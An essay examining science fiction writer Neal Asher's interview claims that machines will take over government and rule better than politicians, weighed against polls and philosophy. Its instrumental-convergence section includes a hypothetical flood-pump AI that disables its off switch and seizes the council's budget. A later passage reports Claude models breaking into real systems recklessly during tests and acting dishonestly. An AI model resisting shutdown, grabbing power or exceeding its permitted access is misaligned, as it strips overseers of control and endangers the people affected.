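# Neal Asher on government by artificial intelligence instead of politicians

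## Neal Asher, the Polity novels and the record of his statements

Neal Asher is a British science fiction writer, best known for his novels about the Polity, an interstellar civilisation governed by artificial intelligences (AIs) instead of human politicians. He has also talked about AI government as a real possibility. In interviews since about 2003, he has said that thinking machines will take over management from people and may do it better than politicians. These remarks are short and scattered through interviews mostly about his books, so a reader has to work out when he made each one and whether he was talking about the real world or a fictional one.

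Neal Asher was born in 1961 in Billericay, Essex, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Asher, Neal*. In *Cult of Me Interview* (2020) and older interviews he posted around it, Asher recalls working in engineering, where he made tools and programmed computerised machine tools, and later becoming self-employed, earning wages in the summer and writing in the winter. He told Fantasy Book Critic (2007) that his jobs also included coal deliveries, skip lorries, building work and tree felling. A small magazine published his first story in 1989 and paid him with one free copy. Macmillan took him on in 2000 and published *Gridlinked*, his first full-length novel, in 2001. He has published more books since then, up to *Dark Diamond* in 2025. In SFFWorld's *Interview with Neal Asher* (2006), he said that his machine-tool work lay behind the robot factories in his novels, but that his interest in robots and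 AI "arose more from my reading than anything else".

### The Polity

In 2019 Asher wrote an outline of the Polity's history for Macmillan's website, and he posted it on his blog in March 2020. In the outline, people first spread through the solar system under national governments, world and moon governments and large corporations, all of which use AIs for their own gain. A scientist named Iverus Skaidon links his mind directly to a computer and invents faster-than-light travel just before the link destroys his mind. Colonists scatter across the galaxy, most of them frozen in their ships. The AIs then remove the human rulers in a nearly bloodless coup, the Quiet War, and guide a second wave of settlers outwards, who often run into the first. Travellers mostly step from world to world through gates called runcibles. The ruling AI, Earth Central, heads the Polity.

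The Polity has enemies both outside and inside its border. The prador, giant crab-like aliens, attack it on first contact, and billions die as it retreats. Prador loathe AI and don't use it. In Asher's telling this decides the war, because the Polity's AIs can expand industrial production and develop new technology faster than the prador can destroy ships. The war ends in an uneasy truce. Inside the Polity, Separatists use terrorism to try to secede from it and its ruling AIs. Ian Cormac, an agent of Earth Central Security and the hero of a five-book series and its prequel, spends much of his time dealing with them. Some AIs are also dangerous. Certain drones and warships, left without a place after the war, have come to despise humanity, and an AI called Penny Royal went insane under orders that no soldier should have to obey. *Neal Asher Interview and The Skinner Review*, by the interviewer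 John Markley, records Asher's summary from about 2008 that the Polity is more or less settled but its ruling AIs "are not always benevolent".

Asher got the idea of AI rule from Iain M. Banks, whose Culture is a fictional interstellar society run by AIs. SelfAwarePatterns' *Recommendation* (2017) describes the Culture as far more utopian than the Polity. Asher told SFFWorld that in the Polity books he had "run with the AIs-in-charge idea", and he thanked Banks for his drones in the acknowledgements of *Polity Agent*.

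He designed much of the rest to make storytelling easier. "I wanted a far future in which I could tell any story," he writes in *An introduction to Neal Asher's Polity Universe books*, the publisher's version of the same outline. He told Markley that he wanted to use every science fiction device he had ever enjoyed, which required a high-tech civilisation and primitive worlds for it to encounter. The early colonists account for the primitive worlds. The novel *Brass Man* can therefore contain both a nanotechnology that takes over a starship and a knight in armour on an alien mount.

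### The interviews and their dates

In February 2020 Asher began posting his large collection of old interviews on his neglected blog, whose address contains the name of his second Macmillan novel, *The Skinner*. A post's date can therefore be many years later than the interview it contains. Copies of many of the posts are on a separate website under his own name, where his 2013 *Interview for Angelica Jones* is on the same page as several of them. Asher had lost track of some of the originals. In *Interview for Ali Mirenayat*, Asher (2020) remembers giving the interview in 2017 but says he has no idea where it went.

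The earliest of the main interviews is also the hardest to date. It took place in an Essex pub, the Quart Pot, and when Asher posted it he guessed that it came "from maybe 16 years ago", which would mean 2004. But the transcript suggests late spring or early summer of 2003, almost seventeen years before the post. The interviewer notes that *Gridlinked* is due out in the United States in autumn 2003. Asher calls SARS, the respiratory disease that spread internationally in the first half of that year, "very topical at the minute", and mentions that his second summer away from contract grass cutting is just starting.

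The main statements, by the year in which he made them, are these:

- About 2003: the Quart Pot interview. Asher posted the transcript on 25 February 2020.
- 2004: an interview with Tomas L. Martin for Crowsnest, at the time when the novel *Cowl* had just come out. Asher posted it on 16 April 2020.
- 2015: an interview for the magazine SFX, mainly useful here for his politics. SFX printed extracts in January, and in the same month Asher (2015), in *SFX Interview*, published the full text.
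- 2015: Barnes & Noble's *All About A.I., Sprawling Future Histories, and Dino-Men*, an interview on the bookseller's own site. It has no date, but it marks the release of *Dark Intelligence*, a novel of that year.
- 2017: the interview for Ali Mirenayat. Asher posted it on 29 February 2020.
- 2018: an interview for WIRED's podcast, *Geek's Guide to the Galaxy*. The science fiction author David Barr Kirtley hosts the show, and Geek's Guide to the Galaxy's *About* page lists WIRED among the places where its interviews have appeared.

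The Quart Pot interview was a conversation over a drink, and its transcript is missing some of the questions, though the exchange about AI government is complete. In the Mirenayat interview, each answer is a sentence or a short paragraph, and one is just "Yes". Asher found it "a tad terse" when he reread it, and said this was because he had answered the same questions again and again. If an argument from 2003 is missing in 2017, he may have been bored with repeating it, or he may have changed his mind.

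### How far the novels count as evidence

Asher has written far more about AI rulers in fiction than he has said about them in interviews, and he has given readers several reasons to be careful about using the novels to fill the gaps. In 2006 he told SFFWorld that "my paramount aim is to entertain", and when SFX asked about the horror in his books, he also said that he wanted to entertain. In 2017 Mirenayat asked how close his science fiction was to reality. Asher replied that some details were close and that the questions in the books were real ones, including how people will deal with AI. He then added: "However, I am no prophet." In context, this disclaimer applies fairly narrowly to the answers the novels give, and he still treats the questions as serious.

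Asher told Markley that readers will not find "didactic political bullshit" in his books, because he puts entertainment and story first. In a 2007 interview with a Croatian reader, he allowed that everyday problems "come into the equation" but said that tackling them was not his main aim. He also dislikes it when critics find messages in his work. One review of *Mason's Rats*, three short stories about rats that are learning to use tools, was almost as long as the stories and full of political and deep meanings. Asher said in the Quart Pot that he had simply been enjoying himself, and that the reviewer was "talking bollocks".

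Asher's opinions still enter his fiction. In the same answer to Markley he said that the books do deal with some "deeper" issues, and later in the interview he called himself "an opinionated sod", which he thinks a writer must be to write with any sincerity. He told SFX that truth is one of a writer's most important tools, even in "some way out stuff". Politics gets into his stories "by osmosis", according to Gizmodo's *Space Opera Author Neal Asher Makes It Up As He Goes*, a short notice of a video interview. A reader who has only the novel cannot tell which parts came in that way.

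Asher's other future history, the Owner trilogy, shows that his settings can be a poor guide to his environmental views. The three novels, about an oppressive human state on a near-future Earth, grew out of earlier short stories in which Earth was overcrowded and tyrannical. Asher said in 2013 that he wrote those stories when he "still believed the messages of doom" from green campaign groups. He had stopped believing them by the time he discussed the novels. The stories did not require him to reuse the same Earth, but he chose a dystopia because he had never written one.

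A character's speech is weaker evidence still, because a novelist can write a line without believing it. In *Cowl*, a time-travel novel outside the Polity series, a human from the far future tells a man from nearer our own time that his people squandered their fossil fuels instead of using them to get off the planet. Asher quoted this line in the Quart Pot, and the complaint can be counted as his own because he then added that fossil fuels power our technology "and we're just powering ourselves nowhere".

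The same caution applies to the machines. The Quart Pot interviewer asked whether Golem, the Polity's androids, are moral people unless something drives them mad. "No, basically," said Asher, who is tired of androids that are always good guys and likes it when one does the unexpected. His Golem are partly a joke at the expense of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm a human being. So neither a murderous android nor a kindly ruling AI in the novels shows what Asher expects of real machines. The plots also favour trouble, because he follows the novelist John Braine's rule that a good book should have conflict on every page. He usually sets the action at the Polity's border and gives little space to ordinary life under settled AI government, where little goes wrong.

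Asher told Barnes & Noble that the Owner trilogy was "my shot at thinking hard about the future". He said its closeness to the present held him back, whereas in the Polity he could "let rip" with science that borders on magic. By his own account, he took more care over prediction in the future with human rulers than in the one with AI rulers.

In many interviews, too, Asher is only describing his fictional setting. When he said around 2008 that the ruling AIs are not always benevolent, and in 2017 that benevolent AIs run the Polity, he was loosely summarising his novels for different interviewers. The two summaries are in tension, but neither is a forecast about real machines, so they are not evidence that he changed his mind about real AI. He sometimes moves from fiction to reality within a sentence. The 2017 remark starts with the Polity's AIs and ends with a general claim about what drives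 human politicians, and only that claim is about the real world.

Asher did not always give a straight answer to questions about the real world, either. When Martin asked him in 2004 whether a machine would ever take over the work of government "in our world", he answered that part of the question with a joke about politicians. The Quart Pot interviewer asked whether critics were right to compare the Polity with the Culture. Asher agreed that the two could be compared, but then turned to real machines. "We're making thinking machines now," he said, and of their taking over, he said "it will happen."

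## Why he expects machines to take over government

In the Quart Pot, Asher took about two hundred words to explain why he thinks machines will end up in charge. Call it the argument from competence. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. People make tools to do things better than they can do them unaided. His example is a pair of pliers, which grips harder than a hand.
2. People are now making machines that think.
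3. At some point, therefore, some machines will think better than people.
4. Those machines "will naturally take over".
5. They will work as managers and do it better than people, because they can be on the job day and night and never have a hangover.

Asher also has "a cynical view of human nature", which he thinks the newspapers confirm, and he can hardly imagine people running their own affairs without "stuffing it up". His prediction doesn't depend on this cynicism, since machines that outthink people could replace a good government as easily as a bad one, but the cynicism is more relevant to whether anyone should mind the takeover.

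### Three claims in one answer

Asher makes three claims without distinguishing between them: that machines will take over, that they will manage better than people, and that this would be welcome. He is most definite about the takeover, which he says will happen whether or not the machines use violence.

But a violent takeover would give people little reason to expect good management afterwards. A machine could win power because it was better at fighting or deceiving people, and then run things badly, or run them well for some purpose of its own. So the prediction of a takeover could be right even if the promise of better management is wrong. Machines could also become excellent managers without gaining power, if people refused to put them in charge.

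His stated reasons for expecting better management are stamina and sobriety. Both are useful in a manager, but they only show that a machine could work longer hours. Any claim about its judgement has to come from the third step, that machines will think better. (In other interviews he adds that they would lack human drives, which is a separate argument.)

The claim that AI rule would be welcome has the least support. Asher calls Banks's treatment of the Culture "absolutely right", but he may mean only that it is plausible, because he is talking about "what could happen in the future and how things would run". He also calls the idea "perfectly logical - and what a way to go", which sounds enthusiastic, though "a way to go" can also mean a way to die. His cynicism gives him a better reason to welcome the machines. If people always govern badly, a machine government doesn't have to be very good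 to be an improvement. But it could still be worse, and it would be built by the people whose nature he distrusts.

The interviewer then raised the darker possibility that machines would not need people. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, had popularised the idea of a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence grows so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. By the interviewer's account, Vinge seemed to expect people to "go pop because the machines won't need us" within 20 to 50 years of the 2003 interview. Asher knew the idea and described it as an "AI snowball effect". He said "There's that view" and moved on to plagues. Antibiotics breed resistant bacteria, he explained, just as a poison that kills 998 rats in a thousand leaves two resistant ones to breed. The conversation then turned to getting off the planet and did not return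 to whether machines would need people.

It would be unfair to make too much of a change of subject in a pub, but his argument does have a gap at that point. He gives no reason in this conversation why the machines would go on looking after us. He needs one, because machines that think better than people in every respect may have no use for human labour or advice.

### The Quiet War

Asher's fiction describes more fully how a takeover might go. *Quiet War*, a blog essay of February 2026, quotes an abridged passage about it from *Brass Man*. In this passage, even the word "war" is too dramatic for "a slow usurpation of human political and military power". The public had long held its human leaders in contempt, and it soon realised that the AIs "were better at running everything". It is also hard to motivate people to revolt "when they are extremely comfortable and well off".

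This history is fictional, and Asher doesn't offer it as a forecast, but it suggests what "naturally" might mean in the fourth step of his argument. In the passage, the AIs take power, people like the results, and contempt for the old leaders helps explain why nobody fights to bring them back. This doesn't amount to consent, because nobody in the quoted lines chooses the AIs, and "usurpation" means taking power without a right to it. Asher calls the same event a coup in his outline of the series. The quotation doesn't show how much force the AIs used, because it goes straight from the usurpation to the public's reaction.

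*Quiet War* also argues that a real quiet war has already begun, without any coordinated attack. Finance, hiring, media, logistics and government all use AI systems, and people hand decisions to them a few at a time without ever agreeing to the whole transfer. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the essay cites researchers who doubt that people can evaluate a machine's recommendations and expect them to approve whatever it suggests. On this account, power could pass to machines without a coup, even if no machine wanted it.

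This kind of gradual delegation fits the word "naturally" better than a coup does. But it might stop short of full machine rule, for a reason suggested by another remark from the Quart Pot. Asher said that wonderful police technology wouldn't end crime as one might expect, because criminals are in an arms race with the police. He didn't apply this point to AI rule, but governments with AIs of their own could similarly compete with any machine that tried to replace them.

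### Would people accept it?

In *Brass Man* the public despises its politicians and is content with the machines. Several pollsters have asked real people about something similar. A quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country, according to *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, a report by Spain's IE University on its 2019 survey. In Britain, Germany and the Netherlands it was a third. The survey sampled 2,500 adults, according to Bischof's *A surprising number of people trust AI to make better policy decisions*.

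In 2021 the same university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of members of parliament and giving the empty seats to an AI with access to their data. IE University reported that 51% of Europeans were in favour, but only 31% of Britons. CNBC reported 66% support in Spain and about 75% in China, while 60% of Americans were opposed. Over 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported the idea, but most people over 55 did not.

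The 2019 question was about AI deciding the direction of the country, while the 2021 question was about AI sitting in a parliament alongside human members, so the results don't establish that support doubled in two years. British support hardly differed between the two surveys.

*Democracy by algorithm* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan about AI that helps MPs make better decisions and, separately, about AI or robots that decide instead of MPs. People in both countries were more willing to accept AI that helps MPs, and resistance to replacing MPs was especially strong in the UK. Pressat's press release about the research, *As the UK government expands its use of AI, a new study*, puts British opposition to replacement at 80%.

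Young Americans are more divided. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, taken in autumn 2025. Pollsters asked whether to take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI control the majority of policy decisions. Of those polled, 41% were in favour, 49% were against and the rest were unsure. The Washington Times (2025) reports that 55% of conservatives and 28% of liberals were in favour. The Heartland Institute sponsored the poll and presented the result as a threat to liberty. The poll did not include voters aged 40 and over, who are more sceptical in the European and British surveys.

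The poll question closest to Asher's tireless AI manager is about the workplace. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) asked 3,010 adults in ten European countries whether they would rather work for a flawless AI or for a human who sometimes makes mistakes, and 90.3% chose the human. The question assumes a more competent AI than Asher does. People may feel differently about a distant government than about someone they work with every day, so the figure can't be applied directly to politics. IE University reported more openness among young people in its 2024 survey, in which 34% of Europeans under 35 said they would trust an AI app to vote for them.

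Some people think AI would make better decisions than their politicians but would not let it decide. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, holds regular surveys and online discussions around the world. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes a round with 1,052 participants in 68 countries, in which nearly 38% believed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) puts the figure at 37%, but reports that only 3.7% were willing to let AI make the actual choice.

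Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives the project's best-known figure, that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. *Who do you trust more*, a Project Liberty newsletter, instead reports that 58% trust their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trust elected officials to do so. If the newsletter is right, 58% is the share who trust their chatbot, and the share who trust it more than a politician could be lower.

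The surveys also give mixed evidence on whether contempt for politicians would make people accept machines. Directors of the IE University research centre linked their 2019 and 2021 results to falling faith in politicians and democracy, much as *Brass Man* does. But Pickering and colleagues found that people in the UK and Japan who trusted their government more were more accepting of AI in parliament. Contempt for politicians may therefore do little to bring about AI rule, perhaps because people who distrust their government also distrust any machine it would install.

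### Who decides what counts as managing well?

Even a popular AI ruler would need some right to rule, and competence doesn't supply one, just as a brilliant surgeon still needs the patient's permission to operate. Asher's comparison with pliers has the same problem, because pliers grip better than a hand but a person chooses what to grip. He could reply that choosing is a kind of thinking, so a machine that thinks better would also choose better, but someone would still have to define "better".

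Suppose a city has £10 million to spend on transport, and an AI can forecast the effects of every scheme perfectly. (The example is not Asher's.) New roads in the centre would save 90,000 residents ten hours a year each, or 900,000 hours in all. A bus line to a poor estate on the outskirts would save 10,000 residents sixty hours each, or 600,000 hours. If the aim is to save as many hours as possible, the city should build the roads. If an hour counts double for the people on the estate, because they are poorer and have the longest journeys, the bus line is better, by 1.2 million to 900,000. Forecasting can make the estimates of hours saved accurate, but it can't determine how much an hour on the estate should count.

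Competence would still be very valuable. The AI might find a cheaper bus route that a tired committee had missed, leaving enough money for half the roads. Asher's argument is strongest for waste and careless planning of this kind, because nobody has to decide whose interests come first when everybody gains. Other decisions require someone to set how much weight each person's interests get. If the elected council does that, people are still governing and the AI is a manager in the ordinary sense; otherwise the AI is the ruler. Asher talks about "managers", but machines that "take over" would presumably set the weights too.

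In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman considers several ways to automate politics. His list of a machine's advantages starts much like Asher's: it doesn't get tired, it is hard to bribe, and it can process large amounts of information quickly. He objects that elected politicians also have to strike compromises, manage staff, sit on committees and meet the people affected by a problem. He thinks a chatbot couldn't do all this without supervision, but he allows that an advanced AI agent might do it better than most humans.

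One proposal he discusses, which the writer Jamie Susskind calls "data democracy", would use citizens' data to set the weights. A system would work out what people want from their travel, purchases, searches and other everyday behaviour, to supplement or replace their votes. Lechterman replies that behaviour reveals people's vices and impulses as well as what they value. Some preferences are also hateful or confused, and people often need to argue with each other before they know what they want. Another difficulty is that someone on the estate who never goes into the city centre because there is no bus would leave no travel record of wanting one.

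Lechterman's best case for automation is a machine he calls the "algocrat". It would have read everything that exists in digital form, including criticism of that material's biases. It would know what citizens want but follow its own judgement about justice and the common good when deciding which preferences matter and how to settle conflicts between them. Some philosophers value democracy only because it tends to produce good results. Lechterman argues that if engineers could make an algocrat reliable and safe from manipulation, these philosophers would have to regard handing over power as a moral obligation. In the Quart Pot, Asher talks only about how well people and machines would govern, so on that reasoning alone he would have to agree.

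Other philosophers value democracy for its own sake, because equal political power expresses the equal standing of citizens. Lechterman doubts that this rules out government by an algocrat. A dictator lives among his subjects and enjoys privileges over them, but an algocrat would not be a member of human society, so its rule need not place some people above others. This holds only if nobody controls it behind the scenes. If the firm that maintained the city's AI could adjust its weights, some people would again be placed above others.

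Lechterman finds the objection about self-government harder to dismiss. Citizens would not have decided on the laws an algocrat made, and they might reasonably feel alienated from a society they had no part in making, even if it served their interests. He is unsure how much weight this deserves, since many people might accept the loss of self-government in return for much less injustice. People on the estate might be delighted with their bus and not care who chose it, but people in the centre would have lost their roads under a rule they had no say in and could not vote to change.

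## Why he thinks machine rulers could be better than politicians

A tireless and sober manager can still be a crook, so the argument from competence leaves open how a machine ruler would treat people. Asher has another argument that deals with this, the argument from motive. He has never set it out in one place, but two short remarks supply most of it. In 2004 Asher told Tomas Martin of Crowsnest that machines are "quite likely to be better than us. No glands." In 2017, while explaining to Ali Mirenayat why he considers the Polity utopian, Asher said that its AIs lack the drives of human politicians, whose "scramble for power and money" is "just an evolutionary imperative". Together the remarks suggest this argument:

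1. Human politicians scramble for power and money.
2. They do so because evolution gave them the drives to do it.
3. Machines have no glands and did not evolve, so they lack those drives.
4. Machines would therefore not scramble for power and money.
5. So machines would probably rule better than politicians do.

This reconstruction joins two remarks he made thirteen years apart. The remark about glands compares machines with people in general, and "glands" presumably means hormones and the lust, rage and ambition that go with them. Asher also hedges by saying "quite likely", though he flatly predicts that machines will take over, and by calling the idea a "Banksian credo", a belief he shares with Iain M. Banks.

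According to Pacific Standard's *Should We Be Excited or Terrified About AI Politicians?*, the ancient Greeks wanted to purge politicians of their animal appetites, and in the 1960s the American writer Richard Brautigan imagined machines fulfilling that wish. The Jakarta Post (2026) describes the current version of the idea as replacing politicians with "disinterested and incorruptible" AIs that don't need sleep, and links its appeal to discontent. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, roughly two-thirds of adults in France and the United States, and about half in Britain, thought their political system needed major changes or reform. But a system can need reform for reasons other than greedy politicians. Pacific Standard objects that the dream puts a lot of blame on politicians and a lot of faith in machines.

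### Are evolved drives to blame for bad government?

Asher gave a real example of bad government in about 2012, when SFX asked him about Greece, where he spends much of his time. In GamesRadar+'s *Neal Asher Interview*, he said Greece had people prepared to work hard, but "the Greek system" wasted this. He complained of corrupt politicians, nepotism, greed, closed shops, red tape, punitive taxes, stubborn officials and the lies that got Greece into the euro.

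The argument from motive works well for complaints about nepotism and bribery, since a machine has no relatives to give jobs to and no personal use for a bribe. It is weaker for red tape, because a machine that applied every rule to the letter could be more rigid than any official.

Asher was blaming a system here, and political systems vary between countries much more than human biology does. Danish politicians have the same hormones as Greek ones, yet Denmark regularly ranks at or near the top of Transparency International's list of countries for clean government, well above Greece. Evolved drives may leave politicians everywhere open to temptation, but they can't explain why corruption varies so much between countries. Auditors, courts and a free press probably account for some of the difference. Asher could answer that these safeguards are expensive and sometimes fail, so a ruler without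 greed would still be an improvement. That may be true, but the improvement would be smaller in Denmark than in Greece.

### His own doubts

When Martin asked in 2004 whether people are right to be wary of machines replacing them, Asher first answered "I guess so", because people would be creating the machines, which "might take on our nasty traits". He added the remark about glands only after that.

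This concession weakens the third step of the argument, because a machine that didn't evolve could still get greed or cruelty from its makers, by accident or on purpose. In the same interview, Asher joked about what a machine would need to work in government, and said that "the ability to lie and talk bollocks" shouldn't be very difficult to program. He was mocking politicians, but a party that wins elections by lying may well want a machine that can do the same.

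Martin also asked whether personality could become as designable as everything else. "Definitely," said Asher. He said people already shape personality with drugs, education and indoctrination, but added, "We're just not very good at it yet." He was talking about human personality, but if the same is true of machines, their makers could in principle leave out the nasty traits, though their early attempts might go wrong.

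Asher also dislikes androids that are always good guys. In the Quart Pot, he described a scene he enjoys, in which a person tells a Golem that it can't kill him, and the Golem asks why and then hits him. In SFFWorld's 2015 *Neal Asher Interview*, he recalled a similar exchange from one of his novels, in which someone tells a robot that it isn't supposed to harm humans and it replies, "Whatever gave you that strange idea?" In an old alphabetical list of his interests, he chose the Terminator, the killer robot of the films, for T because the Golem "owe him a lot".

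These remarks are about storytelling, but they make it hard to believe he thinks machine minds are good by nature. Golem also lack glands, and they can still kill people. His two positions are consistent if "quite likely to be better than us" means better on the whole, with exceptions.

### Seeking power without greed

Even if the makers build a machine with none of the drives that evolution gave people, it might still seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal.

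Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He wrote that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless it was designed very carefully. It would tend to copy itself onto other machines, acquire resources and resist being turned off, since this would help it play more and better chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make a machine kind. He also argued that survival and resources would improve an agent's chances of achieving a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would pursue them. This is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would all find power and resources useful.

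A small example shows how it works. A machine runs a town's flood pumps, and its only goal is to keep the town dry this winter. If it stays on, it has a 90% chance of success. There is a 5% chance that the council will switch it off before the storms come, and in that case the town's chance of staying dry falls to 50%. Here are three of its options:

| What the machine does | Chance that the town stays dry |
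|---|---|
| Leaves the council in charge | 88% |
| Disables the off switch | 90% |
| Disables the switch, takes over the council's budget and buys more pumps | 97% |

The 88% is 95% of 90 plus 5% of 50, and the 97% is an assumption about what more pumps would achieve. Power isn't part of the machine's goal, and the machine gets no satisfaction from having it. But if it picks the option most likely to succeed, it takes over the budget and makes sure nobody can stop it. The money and the disabled switch would be just as useful for a different goal, such as keeping the town library open.

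In *Stephen Hawking* (2015), a selection of the physicist's answers to questions from the public, Hawking warned of problems for the people whose resources such a machine takes. The best-known extreme case is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that uses up the whole Earth pursuing its programmed goal. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) mentions it among the fears of people who work on AI safety.

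If this is right, Asher has identified only one reason for the scramble for power. A health minister who wants nothing for herself still needs votes, allies and a budget. Lying can also help achieve a goal. A machine whose only goal was to get Greece into the euro would have had the same reason to misreport the deficit as Greek politicians did, even if nobody had programmed it to lie.

Instrumental convergence doesn't prove that every machine would seize power, though. The pump machine takes over because its goal gives no weight to the council's authority. If its makers had given that authority enough weight, the machine would settle for 88%. Omohundro described these drives as tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. A machine must also be able to carry out a takeover, and a weak one that tried might only make the council more likely to switch it off.

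### Would a ruler without greed care about people?

A machine that took no more power than its makers intended could still be indifferent to the people it governed. A pocket calculator, for example, has neither greed nor concern for anyone. In 2017 Asher said that the Polity's AIs lack politicians' drives and also called them "benevolent", but he didn't claim that the lack of those drives makes them benevolent. A novelist can simply decide that his machines are kind, but engineers would have to work out how to make real ones kind. Evolution gave people attachment to their children as well as greed, and both depend partly on hormones, which machines don't have.

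In the *Republic*, Plato dealt with the two problems separately. He forbids the ruling class to own private property, which removes one temptation, and he wants the city to choose rulers who love it, because people take most care of what they love. Asher's remark about glands corresponds to the ban on property, but he offers no equivalent to the requirement that rulers love the city.

Good treatment wouldn't prove that a ruler cared about people. Under P in his alphabetical list, Asher describes a parasite that makes a snail grow a thicker shell, which protects both of them, but the snail can no longer reproduce. He was writing about biology, but a machine could similarly keep people safe and comfortable for some purpose of its own, and they would have no reason to complain until that purpose changed.

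Asher could make a good reply to these objections, though he hasn't. He claims only that machines are likely to be better than people. A human mayor in charge of the flood pumps would have all the machine's reasons for wanting a bigger budget and no interference, and he might also want to enrich himself. A machine without evolved greed would have fewer motives for abusing its position. Engineers could try to correct its remaining motives, whereas voters can't change the drives that evolution gave politicians. Engineers could also test thousands of copies in simulated crises before giving one any authority, which they can't do with a candidate for mayor.

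The reply is strong if the makers can replace whatever restraint sympathy and shame place on human politicians. If they can't, the machine lacks some human reasons to behave well as well as some to behave badly, and it could turn out better or worse than a politician. Simulated crises would also reveal less if the machine could recognise them as tests.

The people who control an AI have their own motives, and even an AI with no interest in money could make its owner very rich. When Barnes & Noble asked Asher which of his characters' ordeals scared him most, he said that none really did, because most were unlikely in his lifetime. But he mentioned a danger "closer to home", an authoritarian government with the technology to control its people completely. Such a government would use the technology for its own ends, even though the technology itself has no greed.

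### Evidence from existing machines

A machine can pick up traits without glands, as today's language models do. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it by or about people who lie and bully. They then adjust the models by rewarding answers and actions that score well. This works a little like Asher's example in the Quart Pot, in which the rats that survive poison are the ones that breed. If cutting corners earns a high score, the training strengthens that habit, whether or not anybody wanted it.

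In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. In October 2026 it called its model's conduct in a separate test, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, "a severe form of dishonesty".

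These incidents support Asher's worry that AIs could have nasty traits more than his hope that machines without glands would behave better. The models had no evolved greed, but they still broke into other people's computers to finish a task. Recklessness is also a human fault, but the incidents don't show whether the models learned it from human writing or from rewards for completing tasks.

They are much weaker evidence about machine rulers. The testers had set the models to attack computer systems, not to run a country or weigh citizens' competing interests. Developers might train a governing machine quite differently. It would also have far more power, so the same recklessness could do far more damage.

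Asher doesn't seem to have commented on language models or AI risk from 2023 to 2026. *Low Carb and All That* (Asher, 2023) and his other blog posts of that year were about diet, exercise, alcohol, nicotine and his books. In July 2023 he described his novel *Weaponized*, whose colonists discover that Polity AIs have manipulated them, but it came out in 2022, before ChatGPT, so it can't be a response to the chatbots that followed. He may have discussed chatbots elsewhere, since he explained in *Writing Update* (Asher, 2019) that he mostly posted on Facebook or Twitter, where he found it easier to dash off a short paragraph.

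## Utopia, the State and his distrust of government

For years Asher used his blog to complain about governments. He calls himself a libertarian who wants as little government as necessary. That looks hard to reconcile with his description of the Polity as utopian, because its rulers took power in a coup and have far more power than any politician he complains about.

### Is the Polity a utopia?

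In 2015 Barnes & Noble asked Asher how his new trilogy differed in tone from the Owner books. He said that the Polity "can be quite rough" but is "a lot more optimistic". Two years later Mirenayat asked him about utopianism in his novels. Asher replied that "my Polity books are utopian" because there is no lack of resources, medicine has cured all human ills, people can potentially live forever, and benevolent AIs are in charge.

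Asher may have come to see the Polity more favorably in those two years, but the difference could also come from the questions he was asked. Barnes & Noble invited a comparison with three novels about a police state, which would make almost any setting look optimistic. Mirenayat introduced the word "utopianism". Asher allowed for trouble in both answers, and in 2017 he said the action usually takes place at the border, so the Polity could be rough there and still be a utopia for the people in the middle.

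Three of his four reasons concern living conditions, which a rich and healthy society under human politicians could also provide. The other, about government, concerns the rulers' character. He doesn't mention elections, rights or any way to remove a bad ruler. His answer is only a few lines long, so he may have left them out, but by the reasons he gives, a society can be a utopia even if its people have no say in running it.

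Reviewers are less sure that the Polity is a utopia. The Register's reviewer, whom Asher quoted on his blog, called the AIs "mostly beneficial, but definitely meddlesome". SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Dark Diamond* (2025) denies that the Polity is a utopia, because some of its AIs are not benevolent and because what the AIs see as humanity's interests can conflict with those of individuals. In *Quiet War*, an admirer of the series describes "a kind of benevolent dictatorship" with low crime, whose rulers deal ruthlessly with rule-breakers.

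Russell Letson, a critic for the science fiction magazine Locus, has been trying to categorize Asher for two decades. In *Russell Letson Reviews War Bodies by Neal Asher* (2023), he recalls that he first thought Asher was writing in Banks's tradition, about AIs that run a society of plenty for its citizens. After a few books he noticed that the politics were different. Asher's galaxy is darker than Banks's, and Letson finds that its dangers require "a quite troubling degree of ruthlessness and moral flexibility" from the AIs, particularly in the war against the prador.

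In *War Bodies*, the Polity is at war with the prador when it rediscovers Founder's World, an isolated planet whose people hate AI and replace much of their bodies with machinery. The Polity sets out to overthrow the planet's rulers because it wants an army of these people to drive the prador off another world. The rulers care more about keeping power than about their own doctrine, so a reader may not mind seeing them fall, but Letson counts the soldiers' autonomy and lives among the losses.

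Asher's point about the border answers part of this criticism. Founder's World is outside the Polity, and a citizen living well inside the border might never hear of it. But the same AIs govern her, and if they will sacrifice strangers for humanity's sake, they might sacrifice her too.

The Polity does sometimes ask permission before taking over a planet. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *The Technician* (2025) describes the case of Masada, a planet just outside the Polity's border where a brutal religious regime rules from orbit. Many of its people have heard how much better life is in the Polity and want it to take over. It will do so only if at least 80% of the population votes for this, and the rebels eventually get enough votes.

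Requiring four-fifths of the population to vote for AI rule sets a higher bar than most real referendums, though up to a fifth could still end up with rulers they never voted for. The vote also only admits the AIs. It does not give people the power to remove them later, and the Separatists' use of terrorism suggests that leaving the Polity is not easy. The people who lived through the Quiet War had no such vote.

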